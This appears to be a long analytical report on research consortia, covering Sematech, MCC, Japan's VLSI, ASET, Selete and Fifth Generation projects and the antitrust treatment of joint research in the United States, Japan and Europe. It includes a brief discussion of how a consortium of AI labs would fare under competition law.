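| New results | Who owns what the joint work produces | Sematech obtained 89 patents between 1989 and 1996; Selete expected to own most of its patents jointly with suppliers |
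| Licences | Who else may use the results, when and at what price | Sematech's planners meant to serve members first and license outsiders for a royalty after a delay |
| Publication | When results become free for anyone to read | Foreign companies that joined in 1998 needed written permission to use unpublished data from Sematech's federally funded years |
| Access | Who may see which work | Selete put temporary barriers between similar machines from different suppliers |

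Delaying publication protects the members' head start and gives them time to apply for patents, which in most countries they must do before the result is public. These terms work best for things that can be traced, such as patents, documents and machines, and much less well for what an engineer remembers after two years in a shared laboratory.

### Generic today, decisive next year

Suppose a consortium's engineers find a way to clean wafers that removes a contaminant nobody yet worries about. The result is far from any product and equally useful to every member, so they share it. A year later, circuits have shrunk, the contaminant ruins half the chips on each wafer, and the first member to finish its new factory can use the method to take the market. If the members decide by distance from a product, they should have shared the result last year but should keep it secret now. The method is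 still generic knowledge, but the member whose engineer thought of it may regret having shared it.

Because studying a result more closely will not settle whether to share it, members can agree in advance that everything a joint project produces stays shared, whoever profits most. Companies can accept this rule while none of them knows who will be ready to use the results first. Once a member sees where a project is heading, it can quietly move its best people and ideas back to its own laboratory.

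A consortium can instead hand work over as it comes closer to use. In 1997 ASET, a government-financed Japanese consortium, passed its results on a new form of lithography to Selete, which the chipmakers paid for themselves. A handover requires some time between discovery and product, and in fields such as AI there may be very little.

### Do rivals share only what does not matter?

Sematech's first two years support the suspicion that members hold back their best technology. Its early success was making chips with lines 0.8 microns wide, which other companies had been selling since 1986. AT&T kept the details of even that process to itself.

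The 300-millimetre wafer is a strong counterexample. The larger wafers yield more than twice as many chips, so no leading manufacturer could ignore them. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size alone, paying suppliers to develop the machines. Representatives of both told Ham and colleagues that the cost outweighed the benefit of being first, and one former IBM engineer called the experience a "fiasco". Developing the new machines was likely to cost more than $10 billion, and more than 20 companies that made most of the world's chips joined I300I or Selete to set standards and test equipment together. The work was important to all of them, but doing it alone would not have given any of them an advantage worth the cost.

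Because the consortia's work was important, a shared mistake about timing had serious consequences. Chipmakers found ways to get more out of 200-millimetre wafers, demand fell, and the expected date for high-volume production slipped from 2000 to 2002. Suppliers that had spent $25 million or more on a machine to meet the consortia's timetable were worse off than those that had ignored it.

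## How antitrust law has treated joint research since 1984

In 1984, Congress settled which test courts would use in antitrust cases about joint research, and cut the damages for firms that told the government about their plans. Firms that do research together can still break antitrust law, but the American chipmakers who planned their equipment together in the late 1980s ran less legal risk than they would have ten years earlier.

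### Two tests and a threefold penalty

The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, explain the two ways American courts judge agreements between competitors. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, almost always raise prices or reduce output. Courts treat these as illegal per se, without asking about their purpose or benefits, and the Justice Department prosecutes the worst cases as crimes. Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, by comparing competition under the agreement with what it would probably have been otherwise. Firms can argue that working together lets them make something better, cheaper or sooner, and that no practical and much less restrictive arrangement would have done the same.

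According to the guidelines, a defence fails as a matter of law if it rests on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. One antitrust specialist who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought that a 1978 Supreme Court decision about a professional society of engineers arguably stops courts from weighing a gain in safety against a loss of competition. If that is right, a research consortium cannot defend itself by citing the social value of its work and has to show that it improves competition or innovation.

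A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case normally collects three times the proven harm, plus legal costs. Before 1984, companies considering joint research told Congress that they could not predict whether a court would find it illegal. An Assistant Secretary of Commerce testified that no major company's lawyer would let the chief executive "risk treble damages, and criminal sanctions" for a pooled research programme. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, quotes this testimony but does not trace the uncertainty to conflicting judgments. The government was not especially aggressive either. In 2000 the two agencies wrote that they had brought relatively few civil cases against competitor collaborations in the previous two decades, but this excludes private lawsuits, in which plaintiffs could claim triple damages.

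### MCC and the vote in Congress

About a dozen American electronics companies went ahead without a new law. In 1982 they founded MCC, which the IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial* calls the first American research consortium run for profit. They based it in Austin, Texas, and chose Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency, to run it. MCC's backers presented it as the country's main answer to Japanese research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inman to Leave Joint High-Tech Research Effort*. Four years after its founding, the journalist John Lannan reported that MCC severely restricted the flow of information, even between its own researchers. One reason was that its shareholders saw secrecy as a weapon against foreign competitors.

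MCC gave Congress a current example of the problem, because competitors had set up a joint research company and no statute specified which test a court should apply to it. A member of the House introduced the first bill on joint research in January 1983, and committees considered ten bills over the next eighteen months. According to Wright, foreign competition dominated the debate. American companies had lost world market share in seven of ten high-technology sectors between 1965 and 1980, and speakers complained that Japan, Germany and France allowed their companies to do research together. In the first votes, the House passed the legislation 417 to 0 and the Senate passed it 97 to 0. President Reagan signed the final version on October 11, 1984.

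MCC's funding began to shrink after a few years as some members left and others paid for less, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. A jury also awarded Staktek, a small chip manufacturer, and its founder $26.75 million from MCC in a lawsuit over trade secrets and libel. The 1984 Act would not have reduced that award, because it limits damages only for antitrust claims. MCC closed in 2000.

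### What firms get under the Act

The statute, which Congress has since renamed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, defines a joint venture by what the firms do, whatever its legal form. Two or more firms qualify if they work together on theory and experiments, on basic engineering techniques, or on turning findings into prototypes and demonstrations. Collecting and exchanging research information also qualifies, so the firms do not need a shared laboratory. They may keep their results secret, patent them or license them.

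Courts judge all joint research that meets the definition under the rule of reason, whether or not the firms notify anyone. They have to consider every relevant effect on competition, including competition in research. A consortium could therefore lose a case because it left too few independent teams working on the same problem, even if its members still compete fiercely in products.

To reduce the damages they might have to pay, members must also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, listing the parties and describing the venture's nature and objectives. One of the agencies has 30 days to publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The protection starts on publication, or after the 30 days if no notice has appeared. The agencies keep the rest of the filing confidential. They do not approve the venture, and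 nobody can use their response, or their silence, as evidence for or against it in court. When a member joins or leaves, the venture has 90 days to report the change.

If a plaintiff later wins, the firms pay damages equal to the actual harm, interest from the date of the injury, and the plaintiff's legal costs. For example, if the plaintiff proves harm of $100 million, the judgment comes four years after the injury, simple interest is 5 percent a year, and the plaintiff's lawyers cost $10 million, the firms owe $130 million.

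| | Without notification | With notification |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $300 million | $100 million |
| Interest | None assumed | $20 million |
| Plaintiff's legal costs | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $310 million | $130 million |

Notification saves the firms $180 million in this example. The lower damages apply only if the plaintiff sued after the notification took effect and the conduct falls within its scope. Members therefore have a reason to describe their plans broadly, although competitors and customers learn less from a broad description. The lower damages also do not apply to a firm whose conduct violates an existing antitrust order.

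In ordinary antitrust cases, a winning plaintiff recovers legal costs, but a winning defendant usually does not. Under the Act, a defendant who wins a case about a joint venture can also recover them if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. This rule applies even if the venture has not filed a notification, and it gives some protection against nuisance suits.

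The National Academies' description of the 1984 Act as a partial exemption for consortia that register slightly overstates the protection. Members of a registered consortium can still lose in court and have to pay for all the harm they caused.

### What the definition leaves out

Some conduct is unprotected even when firms do it alongside genuine research. Competitors may not exchange information about costs, sales, profits, prices or marketing unless the venture reasonably requires it. For example, chipmakers who want to make an etching machine cheaper to run may need to compare their current running costs, but not the prices they charge for memory chips. Agreements about how members market their own products are also unprotected.

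The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 does not protect agreements that restrict or require members' participation in other research, except for terms reasonably required to stop someone misusing the venture's results or the secrets members bring to it. Rivals who agree to hold back their research, as firms in the two-firm models do when spillovers are low, therefore get no protection. The Act also does not protect an agreement between AI labs to slow down their separate research, which plaintiffs allege in a lawsuit covered by Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

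This exclusion limits how much duplicate research a consortium can safely end. Members can agree on a common budget and minimum dues, but an agreement to stop their own separate work on the same problem will usually fall outside the Act. Each member has to decide for itself whether the joint work makes its own project unnecessary.

Ordinary antitrust law applies to conduct outside the definition. Such conduct is not automatically illegal, but violations carry triple damages, and agreements such as price fixing are illegal per se.

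### Production and standards

The *National Cooperative Production Amendments of 1993* extended the definition of a joint venture to include joint production. Competitors could then build a factory together and notify the government of it, as they already could with a laboratory. A venture that uses an existing factory qualifies only if it makes a new product or uses a new technology there. Without this limit, two competitors could put their existing plants under joint control and call the result a joint venture.

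Members can divide the factory's output among themselves, but the definition does not cover agreements on how they sell it. That limit fits the economic models, in which joint sales hurt buyers. The amendments also excluded from the definition agreements to divide markets or restrict production outside the venture.

Production ventures qualify for the lower damages only if they meet two conditions that do not apply to research ventures. Their main facilities must be in the United States, and whoever controls each member must be American or come from a country whose antitrust law treats American firms in production ventures at least as well as its own firms.

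In 2004 Congress extended the law's protection to organisations that develop voluntary technical standards, provided they are open, balance the interests of those involved, work by consensus and allow appeals. Courts judge such an organisation's standards work under the rule of reason, and it can avoid triple damages by notifying the antitrust agencies. Companies that help write a standard and stand to profit from it do not get this limit on damages, so chipmakers who wrote a standard around their own technology, as Webre feared they might, could still owe triple damages.

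### The guidelines that disappeared

A company cannot be sure it will win under the rule of reason. The 2000 guidelines reduced this uncertainty by setting out when the two agencies would normally leave a collaboration alone. One "safety zone" covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20 percent of each affected market. Another covered research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts had the means and the incentive to do closely comparable work. A collaboration outside both zones could still be lawful, and neither zone protected agreements that were illegal per se.

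A consortium of all the leading AI labs would have been too large for the 20 percent zone. It could have qualified for the research zone only if the agencies had accepted three outside developers, perhaps Chinese ones, as close enough competitors.

Under the same guidelines, the agencies would ordinarily treat a collaboration as a merger if it combined competitors' operations in a market in a way that made them more efficient, ended all competition among them in that market, and had no sufficiently early end date. They generally treated a ten-year term as permanent. In one of the guidelines' examples, two oil companies combine their refining and marketing for twelve years but continue to produce crude oil separately. The agencies would probably have treated the refining and marketing combination as a merger. By this test, a research consortium with a five-year term and members who sell separately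 is clearly not a merger.

In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines. The FTC voted 3 to 2 to do so and advised businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. According to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024), the agencies said the document did not account for AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes. Bedoya, a commissioner in the majority, also pointed to court decisions issued since 2000. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson objected to withdrawing the guidelines 40 days before a new president took office.

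Ferguson later became chairman, and in February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a public inquiry into new guidance. They asked which kinds of collaboration and which technologies it should cover, with comments due by April 24. According to the law firm briefing *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they did not publish a draft at that stage. ICLE, a law and economics research group, asked the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone and set a 25 percent zone for research. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for free markets, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security.

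The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November, most of the specialists in the Chamber's AI survey opposed a new exemption, but many wanted guidance. Neither agency appears to have issued a draft by early December 2026. The 1984 Act remains in force, so a research consortium can still rely on the rule of reason and limit the damages it might owe by notifying the government. However, the agencies have no current statement on how large a consortium can be.

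### Japan and Europe

Japan had dealt with the question much earlier, in its Research Association Law of 1961, which lets companies pool staff and money for long-term research. Wright reports that the industry ministry, MITI, could approve joint research and exempt the participants from the country's antimonopoly law. MITI also organised and helped fund large projects, so the officials who gave permission were often the ones who wanted the research done. That made approval easier to get but gave the officials little reason to look for harm to competition.

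The treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned agreements that limit technical development, among other things, but allowed exceptions for those that promote technical or economic progress. In 1985 a block exemption took effect for research agreements as a category, so firms that met its conditions did not need individual permission. The exemption did not apply if competing manufacturers in the venture together made more than 20 percent of the products that the research might improve or replace. ICLE modelled its proposal on the present EU framework, including a two-year grace period.

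The Japanese and European systems can exempt an agreement from the prohibition entirely, while the American Act leaves it open to challenge but reduces what its members must pay if they lose. However, the American Act has no limit on market share, so even a consortium of an entire industry can register. In Europe, such a consortium would be too large for the block exemption, and its members would have to justify it individually. Under the Japanese system that Wright describes, the ministry would decide whether to exempt it.

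### Did the Act lead to more joint research?

The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division predicted in 1984 that the Act would bring "a quickening of the pace of innovation." The IC2 Institute counts more than 200 consortia formed in many industries after MCC, which might seem to support that prediction.

However, the notifications cannot show how many of these consortia exist because of the Act. Firms had no reason to file one before 1984, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. Filing costs little compared with the damages it might save, so even a consortium that would have formed anyway has good reason to file. Other ventures may not have filed because they did not want to publish their members' names.

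Competition from Japan gave firms a reason to cooperate and Congress a reason to act, and MCC's founders began before the law passed. The Act's sponsors repeatedly called it a clarification. If most courts would have applied the rule of reason to joint research anyway, the main practical changes were greater certainty, lower damages and the rule on legal costs. Even in 2000, the agencies thought firms might be avoiding useful projects because they saw antitrust law as hostile to collaboration.

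Firms seem to respond to legal risk, since Sovinsky and Helland found that fewer of them joined research ventures after a later change in antitrust policy. The Act may also have prevented refusals that nobody would have recorded, such as a company lawyer telling an executive not to attend a meeting. Most plausibly, it helped firms that already had a reason to work together. Sematech's members could use the Act from the start, but they also had a large federal subsidy.

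## Japan's VLSI project and its joint laboratory

In 1975 a senior employee of NTT, Japan's state telephone company, visited IBM in the United States and saw what he took to be a one-megabit chip. Fransman (1990), in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, describes this visit as the immediate cause of the project. A one-megabit chip would have stored 256 times as much as the four-kilobit memory chips that first went on sale that year. Word spread in Japan that IBM would build its next series of computers, code-named Future System, around such chips. Japan was also opening its computer market to foreign companies, and Ham and colleagues write that the government feared for the survival of the country's computer industry.

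The rumour about IBM's Future System probably made IBM look further ahead than it was. Toshiba was the first company to put a one-megabit memory chip into commercial production, in 1986 (Chuma and Hashimoto 2008, *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization*). But the rumour gave Japanese firms and officials a competitor to catch and a deadline, because they expected Future System by 1980 at the latest.

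### How five rivals came to join

Accounts differ on who wanted a joint laboratory. Fransman reports that a bureau of MITI, the industry ministry, set up a committee under an industry association, and that this committee recommended the project. The National Academies survey credits another part of MITI and the leaders of its Electrotechnical Laboratory (ETL), a state research institute. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983), which draws on interviews with participants and the project's records, credits the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and says that MITI was sceptical. The accounts are compatible if officials proposed the research and the politicians insisted on doing part of it in a joint laboratory.

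The party set two conditions. The first was a joint laboratory, which none of the forty or so research associations that MITI subsidised had. The second was that the computer makers form two groups. The partners in the three pairs that MITI had formed in 1971 had never worked closely together, and two of them, Hitachi and Fujitsu, were in conflict. Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric now formed one group, and NEC and Toshiba the other. Oki Electric, which was in serious financial difficulty, lost its place. The five remaining companies disliked the plan but wanted the money.

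Each group also owned a joint subsidiary, so METI counts seven members rather than five. The subsidiaries ran the "group laboratories", which did applied work at sites spread across the parent companies.

The figures for the government's share are harder to reconcile.

| Source | Public money | Total | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakakibara | 30 billion yen | 70 billion yen | 43% |
| METI | 29 billion yen | 73 billion yen | 40% |
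| Ham and colleagues | Not given | About $70 million a year | 40% |
| Sigurdson | 30 billion yen | 60 billion yen | 50% |
| National Academies | Not given | Not given | 60% |

The three sources that give an amount agree almost exactly on the public money but differ on how much the companies added. The National Academies survey puts the public share at 60 percent, which is close to the companies' share in the first three rows, so it may have swapped the two shares. The best estimate of the public share is 40 to 43 percent. The repayable public money came as interest-free loans, so the eventual subsidy was worth less than 30 billion yen.

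Spending averaged 17.5 billion yen a year, or about $72 million. The head of Texas Instruments said his company alone spent that much. Even so, Sigurdson estimates that in the early years the project's research funds equaled 3 or 4 percent of Japanese companies' semiconductor sales. METI puts government subsidies to the participants at no more than 0.3 to 0.5 percent of sales, but this figure excludes the companies' own money and is based on the firms' total sales.

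### Inside the joint laboratory

The companies argued for about six months over where to put the laboratory. They settled on a wing of NEC's central research laboratories in Kawasaki, with a separate entrance and dining room so that NEC would not gain from having the others next door. About 100 researchers worked there, and most stayed for all four years. They formed six teams, with one leader from each of the five companies and one from ETL.

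| Team | Subject | Leader's employer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microfabrication | Hitachi |
| 2 | Microfabrication | Fujitsu |
| 3 | Microfabrication | Toshiba |
| 4 | Silicon crystal | ETL |
| 5 | Processing | Mitsubishi Electric |
| 6 | Testing and devices | NEC |

Half the teams worked on microfabrication, the making of very fine patterns on a chip, because the members thought it was the most important obstacle to denser chips. Each team had to include people from more than one company, although most of the third team came from Toshiba.

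Yasuo Tarui, an ETL engineer and a pioneer of Japanese semiconductor research, ran the laboratory. He listed the researchers he wanted, judging them by their academic record, and asked the companies to lend them. Most were under 40, and Tarui and the core group of about 20 already knew each other. Selecting researchers this way made it harder for a company to free ride by sending its weaker staff. It may not have solved the problem. According to the National Academies, close observers thought the project had trouble attracting the best researchers because catching up with IBM was such a short-term goal.

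The members spent about a year choosing topics, and one manager later said their arguments had looked like a quarrel. They agreed to limit the joint laboratory to "common and basic" technology. It handled all the work on lithography and silicon crystal. In processing, testing and devices, it took the basic questions and left the applied ones to the group laboratories. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, Tarui credited much of the project's success to this choice of topics, which excluded design techniques as too close to products.

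The main lithography work used electron beams. An electron-beam machine draws the pattern with a narrow stream of electrons instead of shining light through a mask. The beam can draw finer lines than the light sources of the 1970s could print, but it is slower because it traces the pattern piece by piece. The crystal team studied how traces of carbon and oxygen affect silicon and why wafers warp in the heat of processing. Managers chose to study warping partly because it affected all six teams. For example, the lithography teams had to design machines that could handle a bent wafer, and the processing team had to heat wafers without bending them.

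Masato Nebashi, a retired MITI official, managed the association that ran the project and left the research to Tarui. He thought the researchers' greatest worry was losing touch with their employers, so he let the companies keep evaluating their own people, and the association gave no bonuses or ratings of its own. Researchers presented results to each other once or twice a month and opened their rooms to the other teams every Saturday. Nebashi also drank with them in the evenings as often as he could to hear their complaints, a practice one participant called "management by whisky". Sakakibara, who admired Nebashi, thinks this personal contact turned a group of wary competitors into a working laboratory. Afterwards, all the researchers returned to their companies, and Nebashi became an executive at IBM Japan.

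### Patents and machines

The project led to more than 1,000 patent applications. Researchers in the joint laboratory filed about half of them, or roughly five each. In Sakakibara's breakdown, 58 percent of applications had a single applicant, 25 percent came from colleagues at the same company, and 16 percent came from people on loan from different companies. Tarui thought 16 percent showed significant interaction, though it also means that most of the inventing in a project famous for cooperation did not cross company lines.

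According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, the association built three kinds of electron-beam machine with Toshiba, Hitachi and Fujitsu in 1978 and 1979, all able to draw lines of one micron or less. *Basic technology for VLSI (part II)* (Tarui, 1980) also describes an X-ray lithography system, machines for inspecting masks, and equipment for etching with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Tarui claimed that Japan had caught up with IBM in semiconductor technology and had perhaps passed it in electron-beam lithography.

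The project's electron-beam machines proved useful mainly for making masks, because engineers kept improving optical lithography and chipmakers did not need electron beams to print their chips in the 1980s. The project's less ambitious work on optical steppers may have mattered more. Older optical machines exposed a whole wafer at once, at full size, while a stepper projects a reduced image of one chip and repeats the exposure across the wafer. The association paid for a prototype stepper, and the engineer in charge of it, Shoichiro Yoshida, later became president of the camera maker Nikon. In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Impressive Achievements in Microfabrication Equipment*, Yoshida calls Nikon's later success in the world market a gift from this work. The American company GCA had about 90 percent of the stepper market until the early 1980s. Nikon brought out a stepper in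 1980 and Canon followed in 1983, and the two came to dominate the market.

Nikon and Canon were among about fifty companies that worked with the laboratory but were not members. Sigurdson says the association paid these companies for equipment and services but kept them out of its discussions and did not share its results with them. Imports made up 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment in the project's first years and about 50 percent in 1980. The project spent a quarter to a third of its money on American equipment.

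### Did the project create Japan's lead?

Japanese companies' share of the world semiconductor market rose from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. Their share of standard memory chips was above 70 percent until about 1990. METI treats the rise as a result of the project, and says products using its results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years from 1983. That total is thirty times what the project cost, but it includes all sales of those products, even those the companies would have made anyway.

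Many Americans drew the same conclusion. A study for the Joint Economic Committee of Congress found that the project had strengthened Japan's ability to make and test chips, and American executives complained that they had no access to the association's patents. In January 1980 MITI agreed to license the patents to American companies. The US chip industry's trade association later published a report on the harm done by Japanese "government targeting". The Cato Institute, a free-market research group, called the report highly polemical. Fransman treats the foreign view summarized in congressional hearings as "conventional wisdom". He reports that Japanese firms had already narrowed the gap considerably by 1976, partly because of earlier government policies.

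The dates support Fransman's caution. Chipmakers presented the first 64-kilobit memory designs in 1978, when the laboratory was halfway through its work, and Hitachi began commercial production in 1980, the year the project ended. That chip gave Japan its breakthrough, and *Japanese High Tech Challenge*, an American news programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, put the Japanese share of the world market for it at 70 percent. The project can have had only a limited influence on the 64-kilobit chip, but Fujitsu's 256-kilobit chip of 1983 and Toshiba's one-megabit chip of 1986 came late enough to benefit more.

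All five former members of the project had higher chip sales in 1995 than the other five companies on Ham and colleagues' list of Japan's ten largest producers. Mitsubishi and Fujitsu, the smallest of the members, sold chips worth $4.4 billion and $4.0 billion, while Matsushita, the largest outsider, sold $2.6 billion. But the project had taken in the leading firms to begin with, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of membership from their head start.

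Some company insiders told Sigurdson that the project had helped only the equipment makers. In their view, the chip companies joined because nobody refuses money, and their business departments took little interest in the laboratory. They also complained that the project, designed for large computers, had neglected microprocessors and software. Fujimura's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (2009) gives a reason to take the first complaint less seriously. The capability of the lithography equipment largely determined how productively a company could make memory chips, so the members needed better equipment.

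Besides better equipment, Japanese companies had other advantages that did not depend on a joint laboratory. Sigurdson also points to quality control, which gave them high yields, and to income from their other businesses, which let them keep investing in chip factories when specialised competitors could not. *Interfirm Cooperation in Japan's Integrated Circuit Industry, 1960s–1970s* (2013), based on interviews at NEC, Toshiba and Fujitsu, gives much of the credit to chips that these firms developed with calculator and communications companies.

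The political economist Scott Callon studied four Japanese computing consortia in his book *Divided Sun*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), Callon found that only the VLSI project had a claim to even partial success, which he attributed to large subsidies that arrived when the companies were short of money and afraid of IBM. If so, the subsidies mattered most because of their timing. The project probably gave its members better equipment and a better understanding of silicon a few years earlier than they would have managed separately, but their own spending on factories seems to have done more to win the market.

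### ASET, Selete and a formula that did not repeat

Many of the researchers hoped for a second stage, but American complaints made it politically awkward, and improvements in optical lithography removed much of the technical case for it. MITI did use the idea again in optoelectronics, which combines light and electronics on one chip. Nine companies ran a joint laboratory in that field from 1981 to 1986. According to the National Academies, the laboratory's neutral setting and focus on more basic research allowed unusually frank discussion, and members supported such projects because the work was too risky to take on alone. But a Selete executive told the National Academies that there was virtually no joint research on mainstream chips in the 1980s.

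By the mid-1990s Japanese chipmakers were losing the memory market to Korean companies and the American company Micron, and government and industry returned to joint research. In 1996 MITI financed ASET, the Association of Super-Advanced Electronics Technologies, covering all its direct costs, including $100 million in the first year. The Electrochemical Society counted more than 30 Japanese companies and a few foreign ones in ASET. Also in 1996, the chipmakers funded their own consortium, Selete, committing about $280 million over five years, mainly to test and develop machines for 300-millimetre wafers.

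ASET's first phase included three projects on electron beams and two on X-ray lithography, along with work on optical lithography, plasma and cleaning. It produced 1,288 technical disclosures and 246 patent applications, of which 101 had become registered patents when Fujimura reviewed the results. Fujimura considers the research satisfactory but says it "received little appreciation". Most of it was supposed to improve manufacturing equipment, yet the equipment makers had no direct part in promoting the research. (Ham and colleagues do list four equipment firms among ASET's members, so the problem seems to have been their influence rather than their absence.)

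Selete, which chipmakers owned and ran, had a similar weakness. Fujimura says it gave equipment makers too little of the feedback they wanted from its tests. He compares the relationship to that of master and servant. It was left over from the 1980s, when chipmakers knew more about the machines than their suppliers did, but by the late 1990s the suppliers often knew more.

The technology had also become harder to divide. In the 1970s, the VLSI researchers could improve a lithography machine without worrying much about the steps before and after it. Twenty years later, a change to one step often affected several others. To make copper wiring, for example, manufacturers cut trenches in an insulating layer, fill them with copper, and polish away the excess, because copper is difficult to etch. The insulator is softer or more brittle than the copper, but both have to wear down at the same speed,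 or the wires will stick up or sink. Matching their rates of wear takes detailed knowledge of the polishing machine, the insulator and the chip, and three different kinds of company held that knowledge.

Japan responded with more consortia and divided the work among them. MIRAI, a seven-year project, was to find new materials, Selete was to build them into transistors, and a third body, ASPLA, was to turn the results into a complete process. But a transistor's best insulating material and its best structure depend on each other, and MIRAI and Selete ended up doing almost the same research independently. Although they shared a building, their researchers learned of each other's results only at open seminars and academic meetings. In 2003 the materials makers founded their own consortium, and none of its ten members joined MIRAI.

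Members also kept their most valuable work in-house. "Our processes are not leading edge," one Selete engineer told Fujimura in 2003, explaining that the top companies were ahead and would use Selete's process only if their own failed. Most members ran their own projects on the same generation of chips, so the consortium added to the duplication it was supposed to reduce. They were more willing to exchange information in MIRAI, whose results were further from use.

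Compulsion does not seem to explain the failures of Japanese consortia, though Callon concludes that governments cannot force competitors to cooperate. The VLSI members joined under pressure, while the chipmakers themselves proposed Selete and ASET. But the VLSI members were all behind a common foreign competitor, and they could make real progress on equipment without showing each other their products. By the 1990s, each company's strongest competitors included other consortium members.

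The new consortia may also have been working on the wrong problem. Chuma and Hashimoto find that Japanese companies still had some of the world's most advanced memory technology in the 1990s, but were slower than Micron to shrink chips already in production. Smaller chips are cheaper because more of them fit on a wafer. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its 16-megabit chip to 71 percent of its 1991 area. A year later, Micron's equivalent took up only 20 percent of that 1991 area. Fujitsu quit the standard memory business in 1998, Toshiba in 2001 and Mitsubishi in 2002, leaving only Elpida, the joint venture of Hitachi and NEC.

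## Japan's Fifth Generation project and its staff on loan

About a hundred Japanese computer specialists began planning the Fifth Generation project before the VLSI laboratory closed in 1980. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reprints an overview by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's deputy directors, who describes well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981. The planners thought Japanese computers were now as good as the best foreign ones. They wanted the next national project to produce original science, despite the risks, instead of helping companies catch up with IBM.

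MITI launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build parallel computers for logic programming. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out an answer from them. A parallel computer divides this work among many processors running at the same time. The planners wanted a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. According to Cusumano (1989), in *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology*, they also hoped people would be able to talk to the computer in everyday language and program it without specialised knowledge.

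A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project, and Kazuhiro Fuchi, from MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, directed its research. The ministry paid the whole cost, about 54 billion yen over eleven years. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to roughly $417 million. MITI had proposed twice as much, expecting companies to contribute, but they declined. The project's budget of about 5 billion yen a year was less than a third of what the VLSI project had spent a year.

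### Who came, and on what terms

Most of ICOT's researchers were on secondment, which means that their employers lent them to ICOT and they later returned. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric, Oki, Matsushita and Sharp sent people at the government's expense. ICOT opened with 40 or 50 researchers. Cusumano counts 90 in 1989. Michard (1992), of the French computing institute INRIA, counts about 200 in 1992, but includes foreign visitors.

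McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had visited ICOT and wrote in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1984) that Fuchi borrowed the first group, all under 35, for three years each. Haridi and Sundstrom, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, put the usual stay at about four years. With stays of either length, each post could have had about three holders over the life of the project, so a few hundred engineers may have passed through the institute.

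Because the companies had to agree to the loans, they presumably had the final say on whom to lend. They probably also had the most influence on how hard a borrowed engineer tried to please Fuchi. The companies had kept evaluating the staff they lent to the VLSI laboratory, and an engineer at ICOT who expected to return to his company likewise had to think about his career there.

This arrangement suited Japan, where large companies hired people for life and experienced researchers seldom changed jobs, so a new institute could not rely on advertising to recruit them. Odagiri (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considers a temporary institute with seconded staff an effective way round this problem, but doubts whether the project can be a model for others. The companies' skills also seem to have complemented each other less than in the VLSI project, so the case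 for ICOT depends more on the movement of people.

### Where secondment breaks down

A company that lends its best engineer loses that person's work for three or four years while its competitors share the results, so it has a reason to send someone else. Cusumano reports that members of MCC, the American consortium of the same period, did not always send their best researchers, and that by 1988 only about 30 percent of the research staff came from member companies. MCC's managers hired the rest. These new staff had to keep promoting their work to the members, who had to make an extra effort to bring the results into their own companies.

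There is less sign of this at ICOT. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire was pleasantly surprised by how quickly its researchers mastered ideas from elsewhere and added their own. Gallaire had been the first head of ECRC, a joint laboratory of the European computer makers Bull, ICL and Siemens, and knew the difficulties. But a company can send a bright 28-year-old and still keep its experienced designers and most important work in-house.

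Rotation causes a different problem. As Haridi and Sundstrom explain, the research benefits if well-trained people stay after their term ends, while the companies benefit if those people return on time with their experience. ICOT compromised by keeping most of the key people, while some others left on schedule. This protected the research but made the companies wait for the engineers who knew most. It also only postponed the loss of knowledge, since everyone eventually leaves a temporary institute. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist at Israel's Weizmann Institute, warned that ICOT's software would "simply die" without continuing support from the people who had made it.

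Short loans may also steer researchers away from the hardest questions. McCarthy, who worked on giving computers common sense, asked who at ICOT was studying the problem and learned that nobody was. He thought the subject was probably unsuitable for people borrowed from computer companies for three years, because nobody can schedule a fundamental discovery.

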